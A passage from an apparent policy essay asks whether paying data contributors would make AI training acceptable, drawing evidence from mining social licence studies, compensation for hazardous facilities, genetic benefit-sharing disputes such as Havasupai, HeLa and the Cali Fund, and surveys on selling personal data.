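People can most easily see a payment as a fair exchange if they could have said no. *A cognitive mapping approach to understanding public objection to energy infrastructure* (Upham and Garcia, 2015) cites an argument that compensation succeeds more often where the community controls the development beforehand than where it can only accept or reject the money. The 2024 version of the study by Bonev and colleagues combines the incentives with a local referendum. *Protest Property Rights and Hazardous Waste*, published in *Resources*, proposes a similar approach for toxic waste, in which a developer would offer a package of benefits and the community would vote on it. Some residents would call this a bribe because it openly trades benefits for a yes vote, but it recognizes their right to refuse.

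Economic expectations and fair rules can also raise support together. *Fair siting procedures* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1996) found that willingness to host an unwanted facility depended largely on its expected economic impact and on how risky people thought it was. Siting rules that people considered fair raised willingness further, much as the fair-process effect would predict. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's better-known later paper found that cash lowered support, but this earlier one found that people do care about a facility's effect on the local economy.

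After the region refused twice, the Swiss federal government removed the cantons' veto from the legislation. Swissinfo expects a nationwide vote on the new site in about ten years. Residents near Nördlich Lägern will be a small minority in that vote, so they will receive any payment whether or not they agree to host the waste. Data contributors under a levy with no opt-out would be in much the same position.

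## Payments to communities near mines

Most of the siting studies asked people about hypothetical payments, but mining companies and governments have paid people near mines for decades, and some of those people have lived with the results long enough to change their minds. Researchers have also surveyed people about mining more thoroughly than about most other industries, because the idea of a social license spread largely through mining.

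### Trust and acceptance

Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, followed residents of an Australian mining region over time. Residents accepted the mining operation less when it strained social infrastructure, such as housing and medical care, and more when they had good contact with company staff and thought the company treated them fairly. All of these factors affected acceptance by changing how much residents trusted the company.

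Moffat and Zhang do not list payment among the influences on residents' acceptance of a mine. A company could still spend money on a clinic or on housing for its workers, but residents would be responding more to benefits such as shorter waits at the doctor's than to the money.

The claim about trust comes from a path model. The researcher specifies which measured factors affect which, for example that fair treatment affects trust and trust affects acceptance, and a computer estimates the strength of each effect. Suppose a survey finds correlations of 0.6 between fair treatment and trust, 0.7 between trust and acceptance, and 0.42 between fair treatment and acceptance. These numbers fit the model perfectly, because 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but they fit two other explanations just as well. People who accept the mine, perhaps because they like the wages, may come to trust the company and then remember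 its staff as fair. Or trust may come first and influence both how fairly people say they were treated and whether they accept the mine.

A path model can still rule out some explanations. If the correlation between fair treatment and acceptance were 0.6 instead of 0.42, trust alone could not explain it. Surveying residents more than once also helps, because this year's opinions can't have caused last year's answers. But something else may affect fair treatment, trust and acceptance every year. For example, a woman whose son drives a truck at the mine may get on better with the staff, trust the company more and accept the mine more because of his job.

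Researchers disagree about where trust comes in the sequence that leads to public acceptance. Models of mining usually put it near the end. Bice and Otor's *Social Licence to Operate and Major Infrastructure* (2026), which used more than 1,500 survey responses, reports that for roads, railways, water pipes and power lines, trust has to come earlier, before people judge a project's risks and benefits. If AI resembles infrastructure in this respect, people who already distrust a developer will see less value in its payments, so payment will do less to win acceptance for developers the public distrusts.

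### Fair shares and fair treatment

Zhang, Moffat and colleagues (2015) surveyed 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile for *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*. In all three countries, people accepted mining more if they thought its benefits were fairly shared, if they thought the industry treated the public fairly, and if they had confidence in the rules and regulators. Each of these views was linked to acceptance partly through trust and partly directly. Ratings of all three were fairly low in every country.

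The importance of each factor varied by country. CSIRO's *Chinese attitudes towards mining*, a summary by Australia's national science agency, identifies fair sharing as especially important in China. In Australia, Moffat, McCrea and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,448 people for *Australian attitudes toward mining* and found that procedural fairness had the strongest link with trust in the industry, followed by confidence in government and the law, while fair sharing came last of five influences. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between countries to context, which is probably right but doesn't show which country an AI developer's contributors resemble.

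Most people in these surveys don't live near a mine. CSIRO's *Building trust is key to mining's social licence* (2014) reports that the 2013–14 Australian survey had 1,283 respondents in or near mining regions, 1,562 in other regions and 2,276 in cities. Their answers therefore bear on premise 3 of the payment argument, which is about a public that sees other people get paid.

In 2024, for the first time, Australians' trust in the mining industry depended partly on whether they thought mining communities could hold companies to account and influence government policy. This belief was the third-strongest influence on trust. So a distant public can care how an industry treats the people closest to it, as premise 3 requires. But the communities' perceived power over the companies affected trust more than a fair share of the benefits did.

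The survey also found that 52% of Australians thought mining communities received a fair share of the benefits, while only 35% thought people like themselves did. If AI developers paid only contributors, other people might likewise feel they weren't getting a fair share. The feeling would probably be stronger than with mining, because mining companies pay large sums in tax that the whole Australian public shares.

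Trust in mining rose from 2.8 out of 5 in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. Over the same period, people became more likely to say that the industry listened to them, but no more likely to say they had a chance to take part in its decisions. Voconiq, which ran the 2024 survey, sells community relations services to companies, so it benefits from the finding that listening matters.

### An experiment with letters

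In *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*, McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018) report an experiment they ran for the Australian government to find out what causes people to accept a mine. They asked residents of regional Australia to imagine living near a proposed mine and to read a letter from an invented company, Nortor Mining Corporation. They give the sample as 1,221 people, but their group sizes add up to 1,121.

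Every letter described the mine and invited the reader to an information session. Some letters also included an independent research estimate that the mine would create 200 to 400 local jobs. Others had a section on governance, which listed the environmental laws the company had to obey and promised a committee of five residents, two local councilors or officials and two company representatives. A fourth group got both additions. McCrea and colleagues also varied whether the company wanted to extract iron ore, coal, metals for batteries or coal seam gas. People liked the gas project least, but the added information had much the same effect for all four resources.

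| What people thought or intended | Jobs information | Governance information |
|---|---|---|
| The mine brings benefits | Up | No significant change |
| The area gets a fair share | Up | No significant change |
| The company is open and honest | Up | Up |
| The company deserves trust | No significant change | Up |
| The procedure is fair | No significant change | Up |
| The mine is acceptable | No significant change | Up |
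| I would oppose it | No significant change | Down |

All the effects were small. The letters promised jobs, not payments, so they are only indirect evidence about money. Still, the jobs column counts against premise 4, that people who judge an activity fairer will accept it. People who read about the jobs thought the area would get a fairer share, but they weren't significantly more willing to accept the mine.

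The path model in the same study seems to contradict this, because perceived benefits had the largest total effect on acceptance of any factor, mostly by making the sharing seem fair. One explanation is that people who like mines also tend to expect benefits from them, which would raise the correlation even if information about benefits changed few minds. Another is that a short paragraph about jobs raised expectations too little to visibly affect acceptance. McCrea and colleagues lean toward the second. They call the promised jobs relatively modest compared with the commitments in the governance section, and suggest that a broader set of benefits might have a larger effect.

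The governance section raised acceptance of the mine but did not make people more willing to participate. They apparently liked knowing that a committee would exist but did not want to sit on it. Acceptance rose even though the committee could not stop the mine and was only meant to "facilitate constructive dialogue". MacCoun worried about procedures that satisfy people without giving them any influence, and this may be one.

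McCrea and colleagues asked whether people would tolerate, accept, approve of or embrace the mine, and averaged the four answers. The answers agreed so closely (a reliability score of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum) that respondents hardly distinguished between tolerating a mine and embracing it. This raises a problem for Thomson and Boutilier's levels of social license, although people may draw finer distinctions about a mine that is actually coming to their town.

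### Where money changed hands

*How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence?* (Dumbrell, Adamson et al., 2021) examined 47 published cases from 25 countries, covering mining, energy, farming and other industries that depend on natural resources. It tested ten conditions, including compensation, and found that none was present in every case where a company won its social license, or in every case where a company lost it. The most reliable combination for keeping a license included economic benefits beyond the company and adequate consultation, but not compensation. It also included few protests and little media coverage, which explain little because they are close to a description of a social license itself.

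That combination also included the absence of clear and enforced property rights, which was surprising because earlier research had suggested the opposite. Perhaps people with clear rights are better able to object, in which case novelists with copyrights will be harder to satisfy than people who post on forums. This is a guess, and the cases all involved land, water and other natural resources.

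Three cases show how differently payment can turn out. The Panguna copper mine in Bougainville, Papua New Guinea, belonged to a subsidiary of the group now called Rio Tinto. Australia, which then governed the territory, approved the mine under a law that gave the minerals to the state, so the landowners could not refuse. In 1969 police used batons and tear gas against villagers, many of them women, who were trying to keep their land. Production began in 1972, and waste from the mine clogged the rivers downstream. The company paid rent and compensation for lost crops and fishing, but by commonly cited figures the landowners received only about 1.4% of the money the mine distributed, while the national government received more than 60%.

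In 1988 a group of younger landowners, led by a former mine employee named Francis Ona, accused the older leaders who controlled a compensation trust fund of keeping the money for themselves. The group also demanded 10 billion kina, then worth more than $10 billion, from the company. When they didn't get it, they blew up the mine's power lines. The mine closed in May 1989 and has not reopened. The civil war that followed lasted almost a decade and killed thousands of people, perhaps as many as 20,000.

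The revolt on Bougainville started among members of the landowning families, partly against those who handed out the money. The anthropologist Colin Filer argued that compensation had helped to break up the communities because it reached some members and not others. Many Bougainvilleans had also wanted independence since before the mine made any money. Nobody can say whether a bigger share would have prevented the war, but the same few people would have handed it out.

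Peru sends its payments through local government. Under a rule called the *canon minero*, half of the income tax that mining companies pay goes back to the regions where they operate. A tenth of this goes to the district with the mine, and the rest goes to other municipalities, the regional government and public universities. As metal prices rose, the transfers grew roughly tenfold between 2004 and 2007. Supporters hoped the money would reduce opposition to mining.

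In *Aggravating the Resource Curse* (2011), Javier Arellano-Yanguas found that regions that received more mining money had more conflict. The correlation alone doesn't show that the money caused the conflict, because those regions also had more mining, and so more dirty water and lost land to protest about. The protesters' demands are better evidence. In June 2008, protesters in the region of Moquegua blocked the main coastal highway for days and held dozens of police officers captive. They wanted a larger share of mining tax money, not the closure of the local copper mine. The same company ran another mine in neighboring Tacna, and a formula based on how much rock each mine moved gave Tacna much more of the tax money. When the government set out to change the formula later that year, people in Tacna rioted.

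A levy on AI developers would also need a formula for dividing the money. Pasquale and Sun's calculation divides it equally among the books in Books3. Writers of long books might prefer a division by length, and writers of popular books a division by sales. Whichever rule the government chose, some authors could calculate how much more they would have received under another.

The best results have come where a community negotiated with the company directly. In 1995 the company behind the Raglan nickel mine in northern Quebec signed an agreement with Makivik, an organization that represents the region's Inuit, and with the two nearest communities. The agreement promised Inuit jobs and contracts, a joint committee to monitor the mine's environmental effects, and 4.5% of the operating cash flow once the company had recovered its investment. The mine has been running since 1997.

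The political scientist Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh compared dozens of such agreements in Australia and found that some brought large payments and real influence over how the company treated the land, while others brought very little. He attributes much of the difference to how well the Indigenous groups were organized politically. Many agreements also forbid the community to oppose the mine in public or before regulators, much as the quarry company's contract did.

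### Agreeing to the terms and agreeing to the mine

A benefits agreement settles the terms on which a mine goes ahead, while free, prior and informed consent also settles whether it goes ahead at all. Owen and Kemp (2014) trace the demand for such consent in mining to a long history of abuses of Indigenous peoples' rights in resource projects. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, governments are to consult these peoples to obtain their consent before approving such projects. The declaration isn't binding by itself, and governments still dispute whether its consent provision amounts to a veto.

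Australian law gives some Indigenous landholders a right to refuse mining exploration and others only a right to negotiate. Under native title law, landholders have a right to negotiate with a mining company for at least six months. If they reach no agreement, a tribunal decides, and it has almost always let the mine proceed. The landholders can therefore bargain over compensation but can't veto the mine. Under an older law for Aboriginal land in the Northern Territory, the traditional owners can refuse to allow exploration, and a refusal normally holds for five years. But once they have agreed to exploration, they can't block the mine that follows. Similarly, an artist who lets researchers use her drawings may lose any say over the product that comes out of the research.

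The Mirarr people of Australia's Northern Territory have used their right to refuse a uranium mine at Jabiluka, even though it would have earned them royalties. Their representatives signed an agreement to allow the mine in 1982, but the Mirarr later said it was signed under pressure. After a long blockade by protesters in 1998, the company promised in 2005 not to develop the mine without the Mirarr's consent, which they have never given.

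Rio Tinto made payments to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people of Western Australia under an agreement with them. In May 2020, to reach iron ore, the company blew up two rock shelters on their land at Juukan Gorge, where people had lived as long as 46,000 years ago. It had legal permission, and a parliamentary inquiry heard that the agreement had limited the owners' freedom to object. The company's chief executive lost his job because of the anger that followed. The payments did not lead the owners or the wider public to accept the destruction.

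In the 2024 Australian survey by Moffat and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought a mine needed the consent of local Indigenous communities, and 68% thought it needed the consent of local non-Indigenous communities. But only one of 17 Australian government strategies for the minerals used in batteries and other clean technology mentioned the right to free, prior and informed consent, according to a comparison that Moffat and colleagues cite.

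### From mines to data

A mining company can write to every household near its mine, and the residents can meet and elect a committee. At Raglan, one organization and two communities could represent nearly everyone the mine affected. An AI developer that wanted to negotiate with everyone whose writing it had used would first have to decide who could sign for them, and most of those writers would never have heard of whoever it chose.

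The harm from a mine is also easier to see. People on Bougainville could watch the river fill with waste. An illustrator usually can't find out whether a developer used her drawings, or whether she lost a commission to a model trained on them or to a cheaper illustrator.

People near a mine can cause trouble for its owner, for instance by blocking a road, so the company has a reason to keep negotiating with them for as long as the mine is open. Most data contributors have no such power, though big publishers do, and so did the journalists' union at *Le Monde*.

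Moffat and Zhang's findings are also hard to apply to data contributors because residents' trust in a mining company depended partly on their dealings with its staff. Most data contributors will never speak to anyone from OpenAI or Google, and will form their opinions from the news and from each other.

Some contributors are in a position similar to a mining town's. Paid annotators work for an employer they can name, photographers on a stock-photo site have an account with the company that sells their pictures, and speakers of a small language may have a body like Te Hiku Media to negotiate for them. The experience at Raglan is most likely to apply to these groups. The lessons of Panguna and Peru apply more widely, because leaders can keep money for themselves and people can fight over a payment formula wherever the recipients live.

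## Sharing the benefits of genetic research

About two decades before AI developers, geneticists faced much the same problem. They needed material from huge numbers of people, most of whom would never meet each other or the researchers, and nobody could say what one person's contribution was worth.

### Why one person's DNA is worth so little

Most common diseases depend partly on many small genetic differences, each of which changes a person's risk only slightly. Suppose 31% of people with a disease carry a certain variant, compared with 30% of healthy people. A study of 100 people from each group couldn't detect this difference, because chance alone typically produces a gap of about 6.5 percentage points between groups that small. With 100,000 people in each group, the typical chance gap shrinks to about 0.2 points, so a one-point difference stands out. Removing any one person from the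 larger study would hardly change its result, just as removing one novel from its training data would hardly affect a language model.

Later uses are also hard to foresee. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore kept cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumor without her knowledge, and researchers later used the descendants of those cells in work on the polio vaccine, genetic mapping and COVID-19 vaccines. Even if the doctors had asked her, nobody could have told her how the cells would be used.

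### Who should get the benefits

In its *Statement on Benefit Sharing* (2000), the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international association of geneticists, recommends that companies that profit from genetic research give a percentage of their annual net profit, for example 1% to 3%, to health care infrastructure or humanitarian work. *Genetic Benefit Sharing*, an editorial defending the figure, calls it a minimal moral guideline and argues that paying taxes doesn't meet the obligation, since everyone has to pay taxes. It cites Newfound Genomics, a Canadian company that gave 1% of its net profits to a charitable trust.

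A company that earned $1 billion in profit on $10 billion in revenue would owe $10 million to $30 million a year. Pasquale and Sun's 5% levy on revenue would cost the same company $500 million. A charge on profit also collects nothing from a company that spends more than it earns, as a fast-growing AI developer may do for years.

The committee accepted that researchers might reimburse participants for their time and expenses, but opposed any financial gain from taking part and any use of future benefits as an inducement. It thought that when a small group carries an unusual gene, the whole group might deserve a benefit, including members who gave no sample, because rewarding only the participants could divide the group. Mining money had caused similar division on Bougainville.

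This differs from the payment argument in who benefits and why. The committee wanted companies to share profits because it thought this was just, whether or not it made genetic research more popular. It also counted consultation before the research as a possible benefit in itself, and asked researchers to thank participants and tell them the general results. Few AI developers do this, though it takes little effort.

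### The Cali Fund

International law governs benefit sharing for plants, animals and microbes. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, recognizes each country's right to control access to the genetic resources in its territory. Under the Nagoya Protocol, added in 2010, a company that wants to study a plant must first get informed consent from the country that provides it, if that country requires it, and agree on terms for sharing the benefits. Indigenous communities may also have a right to consent. The protocol does not cover human DNA.

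Cheap gene sequencing created a way around these rules. Once researchers put an organism's sequence in a public database, a company can use it to design a drug or an enzyme without obtaining the organism itself. One product may draw on thousands of sequences from dozens of countries. The company is in much the same position as an AI developer that scrapes the web, because the material is free to download and nobody can tell how much each item contributed.

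In 2024, at a conference in Cali, Colombia, the treaty's members responded with a single pooled fund. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that companies in sectors such as drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology and plant breeding are supposed to pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. At least half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities. A preparatory document mentioned the possibility of raising $1 billion a year.

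The Cali Fund opened in February 2025 and had received $1,000 by the end of that year, all from the company TierraViva AI, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By October 20, 2026, three companies had paid a total of $7,085, less than the fund would collect in four minutes at $1 billion a year. Two others had pledged another $3,571.

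The payments are voluntary, so a company that contributes is at a small disadvantage to competitors that don't. The Straits Times quotes a policy adviser who knew of no country with legislation to encourage contributions. Companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends the money, and assurance that national governments won't charge them again for the same sequences. The drug industry's international federation says the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the federation had lobbied to weaken the fund's terms and called for a "radical rethink".

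Many developing countries, the fund's intended recipients, also objected to what they saw as a lack of transparency in how it was set up, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 12 August 2026* (2026). The fund had almost no money at the time.

Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the fund was still nearly empty when the treaty's members met again in Armenia in October. The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision from that meeting, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirmed the payment rates and proposed a working group to report to the next conference in 2028.

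The fund has collected too little money to show whether payment wins acceptance. It does show how little a voluntary charge may collect when most of the companies prefer not to pay. Communities that were told to expect a billion dollars a year may also trust the next offer less, if Thomson and Boutilier are right that companies gain credibility by keeping agreements.

### The Havasupai blood samples

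The Havasupai are a Native American tribe of several hundred people who live in the Grand Canyon. In 1990, members began giving blood to researchers from Arizona State University because they were worried about the tribe's high rate of diabetes. The researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university.

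The tribe's main grievance was about consent. Its members believed they had agreed to research on diabetes, but the consent form referred more broadly to the causes of behavioral and medical disorders. The geneticist in charge maintained that participants had agreed to the wider research. The form's wording gives her some support on the schizophrenia research but much less on the migration research.

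The tribe objected almost as strongly to the lack of respect. Many members found the research on inbreeding and schizophrenia insulting, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon. The studies weren't making a profit, so the tribe had no reason to complain about its share.

The tribe and some of its members sued for tens of millions of dollars. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, an average of about $17,000 each, and to help the tribe with health and education projects. It also returned the remaining blood. Because the settlement included both money and the return of the blood, nobody can tell which mattered more, but more money could not have given the tribe back control over its samples.

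### The San and the Hoodia plant

The San, the Indigenous hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, traditionally chewed a succulent called Hoodia to suppress hunger and thirst on long hunts. In the 1990s South Africa's state research council patented the plant's appetite-suppressing ingredient and licensed it to a British company, Phytopharm, which brought in the drug company Pfizer to develop a diet pill. Nobody consulted the San, who learned of the patent around 2001, when journalists and campaigners publicized it.

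The San wanted the council to acknowledge that it had used their knowledge and to share the proceeds, though they didn't object to a diet drug as such. In 2002 the council recognized the San as the holders of the knowledge, and in 2003 it promised them 6% of its royalties and 8% of the payments it received when development reached certain milestones.

If the council's royalty had been 5% of sales, the San's 6% share of it would have come to 0.3% of sales. But there were no sales, because Pfizer dropped the project in 2003 and the food company Unilever, which took it over, gave up in 2008 over doubts about safety and effectiveness. The San received less than $100,000 in milestone payments, to be shared among communities in several countries.

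The San kept the standing they gained in the negotiations. In 2019 the South African rooibos tea industry agreed to pay the San and the Khoi, a related people, 1.5% of the price farmers receive for rooibos, in recognition of their traditional knowledge. The payment is based on a crop that farmers already sell, so it brings in money every year.

Another dispute was over the San's own DNA. In 2010 an international team published the genomes of several San men, who had individually agreed to take part. San leaders objected that the researchers had bypassed them and had published private and insulting details. The Hoodia dispute could be settled with a share of the income, but this one was about respect and control and had little to do with money. In response, San organizations issued a code of research ethics in 2017 that asks researchers to bring proposals to San representatives before starting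 work.

### Henrietta Lacks's family

Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, died in 1951 at age 31. Her cells, known as HeLa, were the first human cells to keep multiplying indefinitely in the laboratory. Johns Hopkins Hospital, which took them, says it never sold or profited from them, but many companies have patented ways of using them. *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks' estate over use of her cancer cells* (Witte, Associated Press, 2026) notes that some of her relatives lived with chronic illness and no health insurance.

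All four grievances appear in her family's lawsuits. Law360's *Henrietta Lacks' Family Still Seeks Justice For 'Immortal' Cells* (2024) reports that the family had "no say over the use of her living cells, much less compensation". According to pharmaphorum's *Ultragenyx is latest biotech sued over HeLa cell use*, the complaint alleges that the drug developer used her body as a manufacturing tool without consent and denied the family "basic dignity". Brittain (2026) reports in *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* that the estate sought Viatris's profits and a court order barring the company from using the cells without permission.

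The lawsuits rest on unjust enrichment, the same principle that Pasquale and Sun apply to AI. ABA Journal's *Judge allows unjust enrichment suit for use of cancer patient's 'immortal' cells* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim against Ultragenyx. The ruling lets the estate try to prove its case, which was still open in March 2026. The estate settled with Thermo Fisher in 2023, Novartis in February 2026 and Viatris in March 2026.

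The terms of the settlements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the family gained any control over the cells. The lawyers' emphasis on profits is also weak evidence of what the family minded most, because a claim for unjust enrichment has to be about gains. Confidentiality is a particular problem for premise 3 of the payment argument, that the wider public sees that contributors have been treated fairly, because newspaper readers know that Novartis paid or conceded something but can't judge whether it was fair.

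An earlier dispute over the same cells ended without payment. In 2013 European scientists published the HeLa genome online without asking Lacks's family, although it could reveal health information about her living relatives. The family was concerned about privacy and control. After talks with them, the US National Institutes of Health put the data under controlled access, and family members joined the group that reviews researchers' requests.

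### Surveys about giving DNA

The people in these disputes had already been wronged. Two large surveys asked people how they would respond to a request for their DNA.

In late 2018, Briscoe, Ajunwa and colleagues surveyed 2,020 American adults for *Evolving public views on the value of one's DNA* (2020). The sample matched the national population on age, sex, race, education and employment. Participants first watched a three-minute video about how organizations use genetic databases, what the data sell for and what the privacy risks are. Each participant then considered a request from one of five organizations, either the National Institutes of Health or one of four invented ones.

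Only 11.7% would donate their DNA data, while 50.6% would provide it for payment and 37.8% were unwilling. The apparent rise in willingness from about 12% to 62% may overstate the effect of payment, because respondents saw all the options at once and some who chose payment might have donated if nobody had mentioned money. Earlier surveys about academic research, which presented the request as a donation, had consistently found more than half of people willing. The video may have led many people who would have donated to want payment instead, much as the offer of cash in Wolfenschiessen changed how residents saw the repository.

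The video also seems to have influenced the price people asked. The median seller wanted $130, the same amount per genome as in a business deal the video described. People had little idea what their DNA was worth and probably relied on the only figure they had. Contributors to AI may likewise base their price on a widely reported settlement.

The paper's abstract describes the 37.8% as unwilling regardless of compensation, which is too strong. Some of them chose "unwilling, at least for now", and when asked what payment would change their minds, they named higher sums on average than the sellers did.

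Briscoe and colleagues also asked how 12 policies would affect people's willingness. The policies with the largest effects were all about control.

| Raised willingness most | Lowered willingness most |
|---|---|
| People can have their data deleted | The organization sells access to drug companies |
| The organization never sells or shares the data | The federal government receives the data |
| Each new use needs specific permission | The organization keeps the data indefinitely |

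Sellers responded to these policies in much the same way as donors, so people who wanted money also wanted control. Donors objected more strongly than sellers to three of the least popular policies. Perhaps people who give their data away feel more betrayed when the recipient sells it.

In *Global Public Perceptions of Genomic Data Sharing*, Middleton, Milne and colleagues (2020) asked 36,268 people in 22 countries whether they would donate anonymous DNA and medical information, without offering payment. Most were unwilling or unsure. People were generally most willing to donate to doctors and least willing to donate to for-profit researchers, though the gap was small in Egypt, India and Pakistan.

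Trust had the strongest link with willingness to donate. Middleton and colleagues counted people as trusting if they would trust at least two of five recipients, such as their own doctor, a company researcher or the government, with their DNA or health information. Among people who were either willing to donate or unsure, the odds of being willing were 3.85 times as high for trusting people as for the others. If half of the less trusting people in this comparison were willing, about 79% of the trusting people would be. The link appeared in every country except India.

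This is weaker evidence than it looks, because trusting someone with your DNA and being willing to give it to them are nearly the same thing. The survey was also taken at a single point in time, so it can't show that building trust would lead more people to donate.

Briscoe and colleagues found that the recipient mattered less. The share of donors ranged from 6.2% for a drug company to 14.5% for a hospital, and sellers wanted about the same price from all five organizations. One reason may be that four of the five organizations were invented, so most respondents had no experience to base trust on. Each respondent also considered only one organization, whereas Middleton and colleagues asked everyone about several recipients, which encourages people to compare them.

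Neither survey compared payment and trust directly, but together they suggest that money can persuade many people to hand over data to an organization they have no particular reason to trust. A developer buying licenses needs that result, but people can sell their data to a company and still want the government to restrict the company.

### 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe provides real-world evidence about some of these attitudes. Its customers paid for a kit, mailed in a saliva sample, and received a report on their ancestry and health. About 80% also agreed to let the company use their data for research. In 2018 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline invested $300 million in 23andMe and gained exclusive rights to work with it on drug discovery, but customers received no share of the money.

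Selling access to drug companies was among the policies that Briscoe and colleagues' respondents disliked most, yet most of 23andMe's customers had consented to research. These customers had chosen to buy a genetic test and had not just watched a video about what their data were worth. Middleton and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more hesitant about hypothetical genetic research than about real research.

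In 2023 hackers obtained information about 6.9 million 23andMe customers. In March 2025 the company filed for bankruptcy, and its genetic database became an asset for sale. Its privacy policy allowed it to transfer customers' data in a sale, so they had formally agreed to this. California's attorney general advised people to delete their data, and by June about 1.9 million customers, roughly 15%, had asked the company to do so. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that the company needed each customer's express consent to sell the data.

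The drug company Regeneron initially won the auction with a bid of $256 million. A nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, then offered $305 million, and the judge approved that sale. The nonprofit promised to keep the existing privacy policy and customers' right to delete their data.

The customers' consent remained legally valid under a new owner, but about one in seven deleted their data when a sale became likely. The share who no longer accepted the use of their data may be higher, since many people never read emails from a company they bought a kit from years ago. The data breach and the officials' warnings also prompted deletions, so the sale wasn't the only cause. Deletion also didn't remove data from research the company had already completed.

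### From DNA to training data

When value comes from pooling many people's data, equal shares are small, which is a practical reason to pay for something that benefits the whole group. Open Future's proposal sets aside a fixed share for libraries and archives for a similar reason. Group benefits may suit people who posted online without expecting to earn anything. A novelist is likely to be less satisfied, because her book, unlike a person's genome, provided a living before AI.

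The Havasupai and 23andMe cases also suggest that one-time consent weakens when the purpose or the owner changes. Someone who posted on a gardening forum in 2012 accepted its terms to discuss gardening. If a new owner sells the archive to an AI developer, the old terms may make the sale legal, but she has good reason to feel she never agreed to it.

Remedies from genetic research are harder to apply to AI. Arizona State University could return the Havasupai's blood samples, but a developer can't return what a finished model has learned from a book. A contributor who wants control, as the Havasupai did, may have to settle for a say over the next model.

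DNA donors also have a reason to want the research to succeed, since they or their relatives may need the treatment. In the survey by Middleton and colleagues, the odds of being willing to donate were 2.7 times as high among people with personal experience of genetics, such as patients and people who work in the field, as among people unfamiliar with it. An illustrator's experience of AI may be losing a commission to it, so more familiarity with AI could make her less willing to contribute.

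Genetic researchers can often reach people through a doctor, whom people trust most with their data, although the care.data scheme lost patients' acceptance even though it collected data through family doctors. Most people who contribute data to AI developers have no such intermediary. A novelist may have an agent or a writers' union, but someone who posted restaurant reviews has nobody she trusts to tell her whether a developer's offer is reasonable.

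## How data contributors respond when AI companies pay

Contributors can accept money for their data without approving of AI training. A novelist could sell her old social media posts to a stranger for a dollar and claim $1,500 for a pirated book, yet still believe that nobody should train a model on novels without asking. The sale shows only that she would rather have the dollar than keep the posts to herself, and the claim shows only that she wants money a company owes her. Premise 2 of the payment argument, that contributors would regard payment as putting right the way developers took their data, requires something close to approval. But sales and claims are much easier to count than opinions, and companies have an obvious reason to present them as approval.

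### Selling data

In the EU, companies that provide AI systems for hiring have to check them for discrimination, which requires sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) examines what would persuade European job seekers to share this data, using answers from 795 of them. Each person saw five pairs of hypothetical schemes and chose one from each pair, or neither. The schemes differed in seven ways, including who stored the data, what it was for, and whether people got nothing, a $1 gift card or a $5 gift card. This method, called conjoint analysis, lets researchers work out how much weight people give each feature.

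Of the seven features, payment carried the most weight (23.6%), ahead of storage (20.3%) and purpose (19.2%). But when the same people ranked the features directly, privacy protection came first and payment came near the bottom, with 7.8%. People may not like to admit that $5 matters to them, or they may think harder about privacy when a question mentions it. Contributors who say money isn't their main concern may therefore be sincere and still accept payment.

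The participants also rated each feature's options separately, and He and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 40.3 for no payment, 58.9 for the $1 card and 79.9 for the $5 card. These ratings measure how acceptable people found each term, and hardly anyone would rate a smaller gift card above a larger one, so they don't show that twice as many people would share their data for $5 as for nothing. Storage at a research center averaged 76.9 and storage at a commercial company 56.7, nearly the same gap as between the two gift cards.

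Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) tried to get closer to a real sale in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 Americans who used X, formerly Twitter. In one, they asked some participants to donate their X archive to university researchers. Others were offered payment, either by a single researcher or through a marketplace where many researchers could buy the same archive. The suggested prices ranged from $0.25 to $1.75.

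Offering payment raised willingness to contribute by 12 to 25 percentage points over asking for donations, and willingness was 6.8 points higher with the marketplace than with the single buyer. Suggesting a higher price made no further difference. About 64% of the marketplace participants named a minimum price within the suggested range, so they probably relied on the suggested prices, much as the DNA sellers who had watched a video about genome prices relied on the prices they saw.

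Money had the opposite effect in Wolfenschiessen, where an offer of compensation halved support for a nuclear waste repository. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's model is consistent with both results. Someone selling an archive gets the whole payment for her own decision, and she probably had little civic pride in the archive that money could reduce.

Alizadeh and Gilardi used a procedure meant to make people name their real minimum price, but they told everyone at the end that no data would change hands. In the other experiment, participants were 5.5 points less willing to sell to private companies than to researchers. Alizadeh and Gilardi report that the type of buyer had no significant influence, but the margin of error runs from almost no gap to about 12 points. They had told participants that the companies were not big technology firms, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to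 Google or OpenAI. Among those who refused to sell in either experiment, the most common worry was who would use the data.

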